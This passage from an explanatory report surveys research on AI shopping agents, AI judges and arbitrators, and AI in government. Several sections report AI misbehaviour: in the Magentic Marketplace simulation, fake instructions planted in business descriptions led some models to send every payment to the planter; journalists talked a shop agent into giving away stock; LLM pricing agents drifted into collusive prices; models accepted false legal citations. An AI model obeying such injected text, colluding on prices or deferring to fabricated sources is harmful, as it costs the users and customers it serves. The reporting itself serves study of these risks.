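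Prices therefore stay reliable only if no buyer is large enough to move them and the agents' mistakes are independent and cancel out. The second condition looks doubtful, since many agents run on the same few models. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) describes tests by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. When one agent chose a product, at least one other agent chose it too 73 percent of the time. Agents that agree this often probably share some of their mistakes, although the products may also have been good ones. More specific requests changed some of the choices. Nordqvist's *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (2026) reports another test, by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which eight models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when they had vague instructions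 and had to pay to inspect product details.

In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild objects that researchers tend to compare agents with a perfect shopper instead of a real one. People often don't know what they want until they have seen some options, and an agent may help them find out. This is a fair defence of agents that only make suggestions, since users can ignore bad ones. It is weaker, as Rothschild recognises, for agents that also pay.

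### Agents in a simulated market

Rothschild also worked on the largest of the early experiments, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). It simulated a market in which language models acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. Each customer wanted certain dishes and features, such as live music, and valued a complete match at twice the dishes' average price. For dishes that cost $10 on average, a customer who paid $9 gained $11 if the restaurant had everything the customer wanted and lost $9 if it didn't.

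When the customers' agents started with the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. All the models did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results did not help. With 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on the list, which counts against the idea that agents will search exhaustively because searching takes them little effort.

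The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. It won 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, while the third offer almost never won. In such a market, a restaurant would gain more from replying quickly than from cooking well or charging less. Some businesses also put false awards in their descriptions, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these manipulations, but the fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small models to send every payment to the business that used them.

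These models were at least a year old by late 2026, and their successors are much better at most tasks. But agents still failed nearly half the time when Visa tested them on shopping tasks such as buying a television, according to *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026).

### Agents with real goods and money

In 2025 Anthropic let a model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a shop for its staff, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the model passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. The model also offered staff a 25 percent discount, although they were almost its only customers.

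A later instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models made the shop mostly profitable. Better tools also helped, as did requiring the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. After it was added, discounts fell by about 80 percent, but it approved requests to treat customers leniently eight times as often as it refused them.

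Many of the remaining mistakes were legal. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper was still easy to fool. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal talked a version of it into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

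In December 2025 Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. *Project Deal* (2026) reports that Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled for a week without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The employees brought in the goods and exchanged them. On average they rated the deals as fair, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

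The researchers also ran three copies of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, people had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer (the median price was $12). Yet people rated Haiku's deals as just as fair, and of the 28 who had each model once in these two copies, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. People may therefore end up competing to buy better models rather than to choose tougher agents, and those with weaker models may not notice that they are getting worse deals.

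Project Deal is good evidence that agents can make haggling over a $12 item take people very little time and effort. It is weak evidence about trade between strangers, because the buyers and sellers all worked for the same company and had good reason not to cheat each other.

### Pricing software that learns not to compete

Well before language models could shop, sellers' software had raised a different worry, that pricing programs might learn to collude. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published an experiment in which two simple learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program tried out prices, scored how profitable each price was given the previous round's prices, and increasingly chose the prices that scored best. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. After many rounds, they earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that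 a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

This is the same kind of self-enforcing rule that kept the orange traders honest, but here it works against the customers. With the same payoffs (3 each at a high price, 1 each at a low price and 5 for undercutting once), the high price can last if *w*, the weight on the next round, is at least 1/2. Software that checks a rival's price every minute raises *w* by making the next round come sooner. Customers' agents could make the high price harder to sustain. If they all switched at once to the cheaper seller, undercutting might earn 9, and *w* would have to be at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 3/4.

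Hadfield and Koh mention a less strategic explanation, that the programs stop trying low prices before testing them enough. The distinction matters to regulators because software that tested low prices too little might compete properly after better training, while software that has learned to punish price cuts might not.

The programs of 2020 needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a competitor might have exploited them in the meantime. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that language models avoid these obstacles because they need no such training and can follow ordinary instructions. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pairs of GPT-4 agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The agents' instructions did not mention collusion, but small changes in their wording affected how high the prices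 went.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software. The evidence is indirect because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in how they set prices.

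Laboratory results may exaggerate the danger of collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments put identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. In the example above, a seller with a *w* of 0.3 would undercut one with a *w* of 0.8, and the high price would collapse. But if most sellers rent the same few models, their agents may be more alike than the sellers are. Competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, so a regulator who finds high prices but no agreement may have no case.

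### Who answers for an agent

Agents have made it easier to find sellers and bargain with them, at least where retailers allow them in. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that Amazon blocks outside shopping agents and that other retailers differ in how much access they allow. A shop's own agent may be convenient, but it may also steer customers to the products that earn the shop most. Rothschild expects people to want their own agents that can deal with any business, and worries that large platforms will block these agents to protect their profits.

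Traders also need to know whom they are dealing with, because one person can run a thousand agents under different names. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that would tie each agent to a unique human, including one that scans people's irises, but such systems work only if most people join. Project Deal could rely on a staff list to identify the people behind its agents.

Liability for what agents do is less settled. When an AI agent at a San Francisco shop hired two full-time workers, their legal employer was Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, according to Fortune (2026). That is sensible, since an agent with no money of its own cannot owe wages. It is harder to say who should pay when a customer's agent makes a foolish purchase, because the user, the shop and the company that built the model could each blame another. A European Union directive covering products sold from 9 December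 2026 makes producers liable for defective software, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so it would not help someone whose agent paid too much for a television.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the bargains. Krier says that if a delivery company's agent agrees to pay for using a street and the company then refuses, the residents need a court. Software can hold a payment until the goods arrive, which deals with buyers who don't pay. But if the buyer complains that a second-hand bicycle is in worse condition than the seller's agent said, someone still has to decide who is right.

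## AI as judge and arbitrator, 2025 to 2026

An AI system could rule on a dispute over a second-hand bicycle within minutes, after reading the buyer's and seller's messages and examining the photographs. In experiments, the best models have followed the law more consistently than human judges but given less weight to fairness. They have also tended to rule for whichever party had the better advocate. Humans still issue the decisions in courts and arbitration, although many judges now use AI somewhere in their work.

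### Rules, standards and two views of judging

A legal rule settles in advance which facts matter, for example by giving a buyer of oranges a refund if more than two in twenty are rotten. A standard, such as a requirement that the fruit be of reasonable quality, leaves more to the judge. The rule is more predictable and quicker to apply, but it gives nothing to a buyer whose twenty oranges are all dry but not rotten. The standard can help that buyer, but neither side knows beforehand what a judge will think reasonable.

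Formalists hold that judges should apply the law as it stands, including earlier rulings (precedents), even when the result seems harsh. Legal realists reply that judges also respond to policy, morality and their feelings about the parties, and many realists think the law is better for it. Under the rule about rotten oranges, a formalist would rule against the buyer with dry fruit, while a realist might decide that a dry orange counts as rotten.

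### A war crimes appeal

In 2016 the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn reported an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided the appeal of a military commander convicted of helping an allied army commit war crimes. The legal question was whether he could be guilty only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that required this, and half received one that did not and so favoured upholding the conviction. The experimenters also varied the commander's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he mocked the tribunal.

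In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o each of the four versions of the case 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report. The law students took part in a later experiment by Spamann and Klöhn.

| Precedent favours | Commander | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 100% | 40% | 91% |
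| Upholding | Unrepentant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Overturning | Remorseful | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unrepentant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o and the students followed precedent, and the commander's remorse had little effect on their decisions. The judges were more lenient when he was remorseful, but only if precedent was against him, which neither theory predicts. There were only about eight judges for each version, so some of this is probably due to chance.

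Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges are influenced by sympathy, it mentioned the commander's reconciliation work but dismissed it. When they told it to be a legal realist, it still upheld the conviction and defended the precedent with policy arguments. In the 2026 journal version, they reran the experiment with other models and settings, and 12 of the 14 reruns were closer to the students than to the judges.

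They conclude that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, since nobody would replace experienced judges with students. This inference is weak because students may be unfit to judge for other reasons, such as being unable to run a trial or assess a witness, and still be right to ignore a defendant's charm.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

War crimes are a small part of most judges' work, so *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had asked 61 US federal judges which state's law should determine what a driver owed his injured passenger. An earlier judge had valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

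Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case applies. The experimenters took this to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger seemed more deserving.

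GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52 percent of the time. The judges' results varied widely between versions.

| Court and place of accident | Correct result | Judges correct, sympathetic passenger | Judges correct, sympathetic driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming, accident in Nebraska | $750,000 | 100% | 75% |
| Wyoming, accident in Kansas | $250,000 | 33% | 100% |
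| South Dakota, accident in Kansas | $750,000 | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota, accident in Nebraska | $250,000 | 18% | 33% |

Sympathy had no statistically significant effect overall, but the cap seems to have affected the judges' decisions. Only 31 percent of the judges applied it, although the law required it in 46 percent of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation, and that South Dakota's vaguer test let them avoid doing so.

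Posner and Saran also doubt that all these judges were wrong. South Dakota's test considers where the injury happened as well as where the parties live, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. The figure of 52 percent therefore probably makes the judges look less faithful to the law than they were. This defence is much weaker under Wyoming's rule, yet only a third of the judges applied the cap there when the passenger was sympathetic.

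The judges took part in the experiment in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it interfered with the right to a jury trial. A realist could say that the judges who avoided the cap had seen a real defect in the law. A formalist could answer that the Kansas court was the right body to remove the cap, openly and for everyone, whereas in the experiment a passenger's compensation depended on which judge she got.

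Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but some other models did not. GPT-4.1 was consistent but right in only half the cases, because it always chose the state where both people lived, even in Wyoming, where that was always wrong.

### Law, justice and consistency

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans weighed the law against the justice of the case, while the models mostly followed whichever of the two their instructions named and largely ignored the other. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people.

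Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions therefore has a great deal of power. One sentence could decide how strictly thousands of courts read the law, much as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system decided what its vaguer phrases meant. A legislature could debate that sentence in public, unlike a judge's private sense of fairness. But the legislature would need a way to make the AI balance law and justice, and the models tested did not manage that balance.

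Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied much less than people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* reports that GPT, Gemini and Claude likewise differed far less than 123 retired judges in the sentences they gave for two fictional violent crimes. This would make a defendant's sentence depend less on who was on duty.

Other tests have found the models' answers unstable. According to Harvard Law School, Carissa Chen asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the ordinary meaning of legal words, in more than 800,000 queries. The models' answers changed over the months, and also when she added irrelevant remarks, such as a claim that red is the best colour in the world. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme found that some models gave inconsistent answers to up to half of a set of difficult legal disputes, even when the wording stayed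 the same.

These results may differ because some cases were harder than others. A careful reader could work out the answer to the accident case from the documents, and the best models found it each time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used disputes on which panels of appeal judges had disagreed, and when the arguments are nearly even, a small difference in wording or chance can change the result. AI judges may therefore be most consistent in the easier cases. Newer versions of all these models exist and may be more consistent, but a court would have to test each new version before relying on it.

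### Whether the better advocate wins

Judges do their job badly if they never change their minds or always agree with the more polished lawyer. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested where AI judges fall between these extremes. It used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case. In each of 24,000 trials, two of these advocates argued opposite sides before one of 20 AI judges, some of which were versions of the same model with different reasoning settings.

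Sides were assigned at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. The stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time. Among judges from the most expensive model families (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1), the range was about 66 to 79 percent.

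Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments in half of the trials. If the stronger advocates had won mainly by thinking of points the weaker ones missed, the summary should have narrowed the gap. It made little difference, so presentation seems to have mattered.

A judge can score low because it cannot tell good arguments from bad. This may be true of the judge that the strongest advocate swayed least, a small model on its minimal reasoning setting. The results also do not show that strong advocates sway AI judges more than human ones. Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?* that nobody has run the same test on human judges, who also hear better arguments from parties who can pay for better lawyers.

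The largest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and the older GPT-4o. Much of the stronger side's advantage might disappear if both sides could afford the same model. Otherwise, the poorer side could lose without knowing why, like the Anthropic employees who were content with the worse deals their weaker agents made. Advocates might also mislead an AI judge with invented sources. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophants in the Courtroom* that language models tend to accept false legal references that look authoritative, even when these conflict with information the models already have.

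### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

Arbitration is a natural place to try AI judging, because the parties choose a private decision-maker and courts usually enforce the decision, called an award. On 3 November 2025, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a service for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, without witness testimony. Sinnott explains that both parties have to opt in.

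According to Gorer's *AI Arbitration* (2026), the system reads the submissions, identifies the issues, summarises the case and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then revises the draft where necessary and issues the award. The American Arbitration Association (2025) says in a fact sheet that the AI does not decide cases on its own. But its chief technology officer, whom Suttle quotes, described the idea as "to let the AI lead", with the human reviewing and validating its output. An arbitrator who checks a finished draft may well find a wrong date, but is less likely to notice that a different reading of the contract was possible.

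The fact sheet promises savings of at least 35 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had not issued its first award by March 2026, so these figures cannot come from completed cases. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that lawyers were interested, but many did not want to go first.

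They have some reason for caution, since an award is worth little if a court won't enforce it. In 2026 a court in Quebec annulled an award that AI appeared to have largely written. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how much reliance on AI is too much, and how anyone could detect it in an award that has no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases. The American service avoids the problem of detection because the parties know about the AI and have agreed to it.

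### What courts allow

Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60 percent of US judges use AI tools in their work. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) recounts that an English appeal judge, Colin Birss, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he knew well and put the answer in a judgment, calling it "jolly useful". The US judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing a ground-level trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He thought their answers might show how people ordinarily use the word, but did not think judges should ask them who ought to win.

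That distinction is harder to maintain than it seems, because the meaning of one word may decide a case. Pruss and Allen argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that using language models to find ordinary meaning still leaves choices to the judge, who has to pick a model, word the question and interpret the answer.

Official rules mostly let judges use AI as long as they make the decision themselves. Under guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for whatever they issue in their name. China's Supreme People's Court said in 2022 that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. Ireland's guidelines go further and warn judges against relying on AI for legal analysis, according to Suttle. The European Union's AI Act classes AI used in the justice system as high-risk. In February 2026 a US appeals court commented on a trial judge who had told a newspaper about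 using AI, and repeated a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026).

Such rules are hard to enforce when a judge works alone with a chatbot, and pressure to use chatbots will grow where courts are overloaded. Brazil, which has a backlog of about 80 million cases, is increasingly using AI to process claims.

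### Posner's objections

In an April 2026 lecture, Posner argued that AI would not replace judges soon. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* sets out the reasons, one of which is that the explanation an AI judge gives for its decision may not be what produced it. A losing party who appeals against that explanation could then be challenging something the model made up after it decided.

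Human judges have the same fault. None of the 31 judges in the war crimes case mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their decisions, and three wrote reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. An AI judge's real reasons may even be easier to find, because a court can give a model the same case a hundred times and change only the defendant's character, while a human judge would remember the case. This would be a considerable advantage if courts had the right to test the model and the company didn't change it without telling them.

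Posner also argues that models learn an "official story" from published opinions, that judges only apply the law, and so don't learn how judges really decide. This would explain GPT-4o's behaviour, although safety training might explain it too. Whether that behaviour is a defect depends on whether formalists or realists are right, which experiments cannot settle.

Posner's remaining objection is that judges belong to a larger system of higher and lower courts, other jurisdictions and political pressures. An appeal is useful because different people review the case. If the same model decided both the trial and the appeal, it would probably repeat its mistake. Voters and politicians also influence courts by choosing judges with different views, and they may not accept a machine they cannot influence. Posner said that when a case could go either way, "I want a human to flip the coin so we ..."

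### Hartzog and Silbey against Perlman

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) go much further and call AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. They argue that AI erodes expertise, because people who hand over their thinking stop learning from each other how to do the work. They also argue that it cuts short the steps at which people object, reflect and change course, and that it isolates people, who get used to machines that adapt to them and lose patience with colleagues, roles and rules.

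The law professor Andrew Perlman replied in January 2026 to Hartzog and Silbey's claim that AI destroys institutions by asking what AI is being compared to. He thinks they describe how institutions are meant to work and overlook how institutions treat people now. For someone who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to imperfect help from AI is often no help at all. Perlman wants people to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use of AI. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, finds this reply somewhat beside the point if AI threatens the norms that hold institutions together, but adds that those norms were weakening before AI.

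Perlman's question is a good one for small claims. A buyer who has lost $60 won't bring a claim that would cost $100 in fees and time, so the seller can go on cheating, as the London grocer Francis Newton did with short weight. If AI cut the cost to $20, a claim would be worth bringing whenever the chance of winning was above one in three. The 35 percent saving that the American Arbitration Association promises would cut the cost only to $65, which is still more than the buyer lost. The largest benefits for people who now get no hearing therefore depend on removing most of the human work, including much of the review that is supposed to make AI judging safe.

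The experiments partly support Hartzog and Silbey's claim about deliberation. Models that always apply the existing law would give higher courts fewer signs that a law such as the Kansas cap needs changing. Their claim about isolation is the least relevant to courts, though a party may care about having a person listen. The consistency of the best models counts against their argument, since law depends on predictable rulings.

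Posner and Saran suggest that AI could decide low-stakes disputes in which a clear rule applies, with human judges reviewing the results. The best evidence for this comes from bail, where New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a statistical model could cut the number of people jailed before trial by 41.9 percent without any increase in crime. Few legal questions have a single goal that is so easy to measure. Judges also usually learn on small cases, so a court that gave all of those to AI would need another way to train the people who review its decisions.

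## AI in public administration and collective decisions, 2023 to 2026

Judges settle one dispute at a time, under laws that other parts of government make and carry out. Those parts have to apply rules, find out what people want, and decide between people whose interests conflict. AI can already do much of the paperwork of applying rules, and experiments suggest that it can help people find positions they share. In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued in public about whether AI should ever decide between conflicting interests. Albania announced the first AI "minister" in 2025, but people there were still making the decisions.

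Suppose a town council has $1 million a year to spend on either buses to outlying villages or repairs to the town's roads. The council needs to know how much people want each service. Somebody then has to choose, knowing that either the villagers or the town's motorists will lose out. Officials have to carry out the decision, either by hiring road crews or by hiring drivers and checking who qualifies for a free bus pass.

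### What a summary leaves out

The officials cannot know everything about the villages, so they work from passenger counts and application forms. Herbert Simon, a political scientist who also helped found AI research, thought all large organisations work like this. People can attend to only a small part of a complicated world, so they settle for decisions that are good enough. An organisation can deal with more by giving each person a small part of the problem and having them pass summaries to each other.

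The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who had earlier estimated how long a national plan would take to compute, extend Simon's idea to AI. They treat bureaucracies, markets and language models as the same general kind of system, one that makes a society manageable by simplifying it. A census category, a price and a language model's compressed version of its training text each keep a few facts and drop the rest. They call these simplifications coarse-grainings, a term from the study of complex systems.

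Every summary drops detail, and the choice of what to drop can move money from one group to another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade may contain up to 3 percent dirt and sells for $10 a sack, while the next grade sells for $7. A warehouse owner buys seven top-grade sacks with 1 percent dirt and two lower-grade sacks with 10 percent. Mixed together, the nine sacks contain exactly 3 percent dirt, so they all sell as top grade and the owner gains $6. The farmers who grew the cleanest grain get nothing extra for it. Many farmers felt the warehouse owners were robbing them, but they found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked purely technical.

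AI models lose detail because training them to do well on average means accepting worse results in rare cases for the sake of common ones. A model may also give no sign that a case is unusual. If 98 of 100 applicants for a bus pass live in houses and two live on boats, a model that handles every house correctly gets 98% of cases right even if it fails both people on boats. Robodebt made a cruder mistake of this kind by averaging incomes.

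People also change what they report once they know who will use it. China's leaders judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, and the officials learned to inflate the figures. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar distortion if leaders rely on language models to assess their subordinates, because the subordinates can tell their staff what to write in the documents given to the model.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect a larger change. They think AGI could take over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion, and they worry that this would make governments too powerful, or too weak if private groups gained more from AGI than the state did. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that administration can be automated so completely, because much of it consists of offices adjusting to each other rather than following orders from the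 top. An example from Bullock and colleagues supports this doubt. A model flagged firms as fraudulent and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up.

Part of Farrell and Shalizi's argument depends on weaknesses in current models that may not last. A better model might pick out the two applicants who live on boats, but it would still depend on what somebody chose to record, and people would still have reasons to influence the record.

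### Tasks and jobs

In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, told civil servants not to spend time on tasks that AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. In the same week a minister said that the number of civil servants would fall. Monge (2026) points out in *Government is a messy job* that the first statement was about tasks and the second about jobs. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute estimated that AI could support activities that take up about 41 percent of British public employees' time, but this does not mean that the public sector could do without 41 percent of its employees.

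Monge borrows the distinction from *Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu. They describe a job as a bundle of tasks. Some bundles can easily be divided between people, or between a person and a machine, while others lose much of their value when divided. In one of Monge's examples, an official who has handled a family's case can explain the decision to them better than someone who has only read the file, and having to explain it makes the official understand the case better. In another, AI writes 80 percent of a briefing for a minister, but most of its value comes from the adviser, who knows which department will object and so cuts one paragraph and adds one sentence.

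This fits Farrell and Shalizi's account. The official remembers things about the family that the form left out, and that knowledge no longer informs the decision if software handles the form alone.

Monge thinks AI can already process benefits claims, and that the law keeps a human official in the job because somebody must be accountable for each decision. That protection may not last, since legislators can change the law. The Netherlands has used a computer to decide student grants since the 1980s.

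### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a cabinet that included Diella, an AI avatar. Rama promised that public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible". According to Firstpost, he said responsibility for awarding contracts would pass from the ministries to the AI step by step.

Diella does not have a minister's legal powers. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree named 16 cabinet members and left Diella out. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and the constitution allows only natural persons to be ministers. When parliament met to debate the government's programme, opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The programme still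 passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

Before its appointment as a virtual minister, Diella was a chatbot that helped people use the Albanian government's website. It was still a chatbot in February 2026, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). By then Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, was suing the government for €1 million. She said she had agreed to appear as the website's assistant for a year, but never as a minister. The government denied misusing her likeness.

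Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, some in cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Tirana Times reports 19 suspect tenders, worth up to about €59 million in total. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The agency was still under investigation a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

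The case also shows that an honest evaluator can do little alone. Suppose three firms bid 90, 95 and 100 for a contract, but an official has written the requirements so that only the third firm qualifies. Software that nobody can bribe will still award the contract to the third firm at 100. Threats have the same effect if they make the cheaper firms withdraw. Prosecutors suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

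On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new system of central purchasing and said the government was ready to start building the software, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. The software would draw on more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect documents, and would help officials write requirements and examine bids. People would still make the decisions, so AI would have a much smaller role than Rama had promised 14 months earlier. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (Kokonozi, 2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

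Rama also said that tenders without open competition had fallen from 31 percent in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. Almost all of that fall must have come from older reforms. The fall is also weak evidence of honesty, because a rigged tender can have several bidders. According to Koha, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said in December 2025 that the AI-powered ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial. Their assessment is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Diella was still answering questions on a website.

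According to McCarthy Tétrault, Albania also expected to have 83 AI assistants working by the end of 2026, each serving one member of parliament. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest replies.

### The Emirati plans

The United Arab Emirates has sought to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which would use AI to link federal and local laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Two months later the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, planned to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) on automating its administration by 2027.

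These figures are targets and budgets, not results. The 70 percent figure is also a forecast of speed, and speed does not always improve a law. In many countries, drafting is quick compared with the months in which committees, parties and affected groups argue over a bill. The Emirates can save more time than most countries because the rulers of the seven emirates hold supreme authority and the national assembly, half of whose members are elected, only advises. There were already few chances to object to a bill there, so faster drafting takes few away.

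### Finding out what people want

If a council holds a vote on buses and roads, it won't learn what compromise residents might accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of an AI mediator designed to find such compromises. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions should rest on free discussion among equals.

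Each person in a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winning statement. Members then criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new one.

The voting rule compares the statements in pairs. Suppose five residents consider three statements: spend everything on buses, spend everything on roads, or run fewer buses and repair the worst roads.

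| Number of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Buses | Mixed plan | Roads |
| 2 | Roads | Mixed plan | Buses |
| 1 | Mixed plan | Buses | Roads |

Only one resident likes the mixed plan best, but it wins because it beats both buses and roads by three to two.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points after mediation, whereas people who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together. The revised statements also gave critics in the minority more weight than their share of the group.

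The system's advantage over human mediators was modest, and those mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The system also did not check facts, so a group could have agreed on something false. Participants did not have to fund what they agreed on either, and residents who all endorse "fair access to transport" may still disagree about cutting a bus service.

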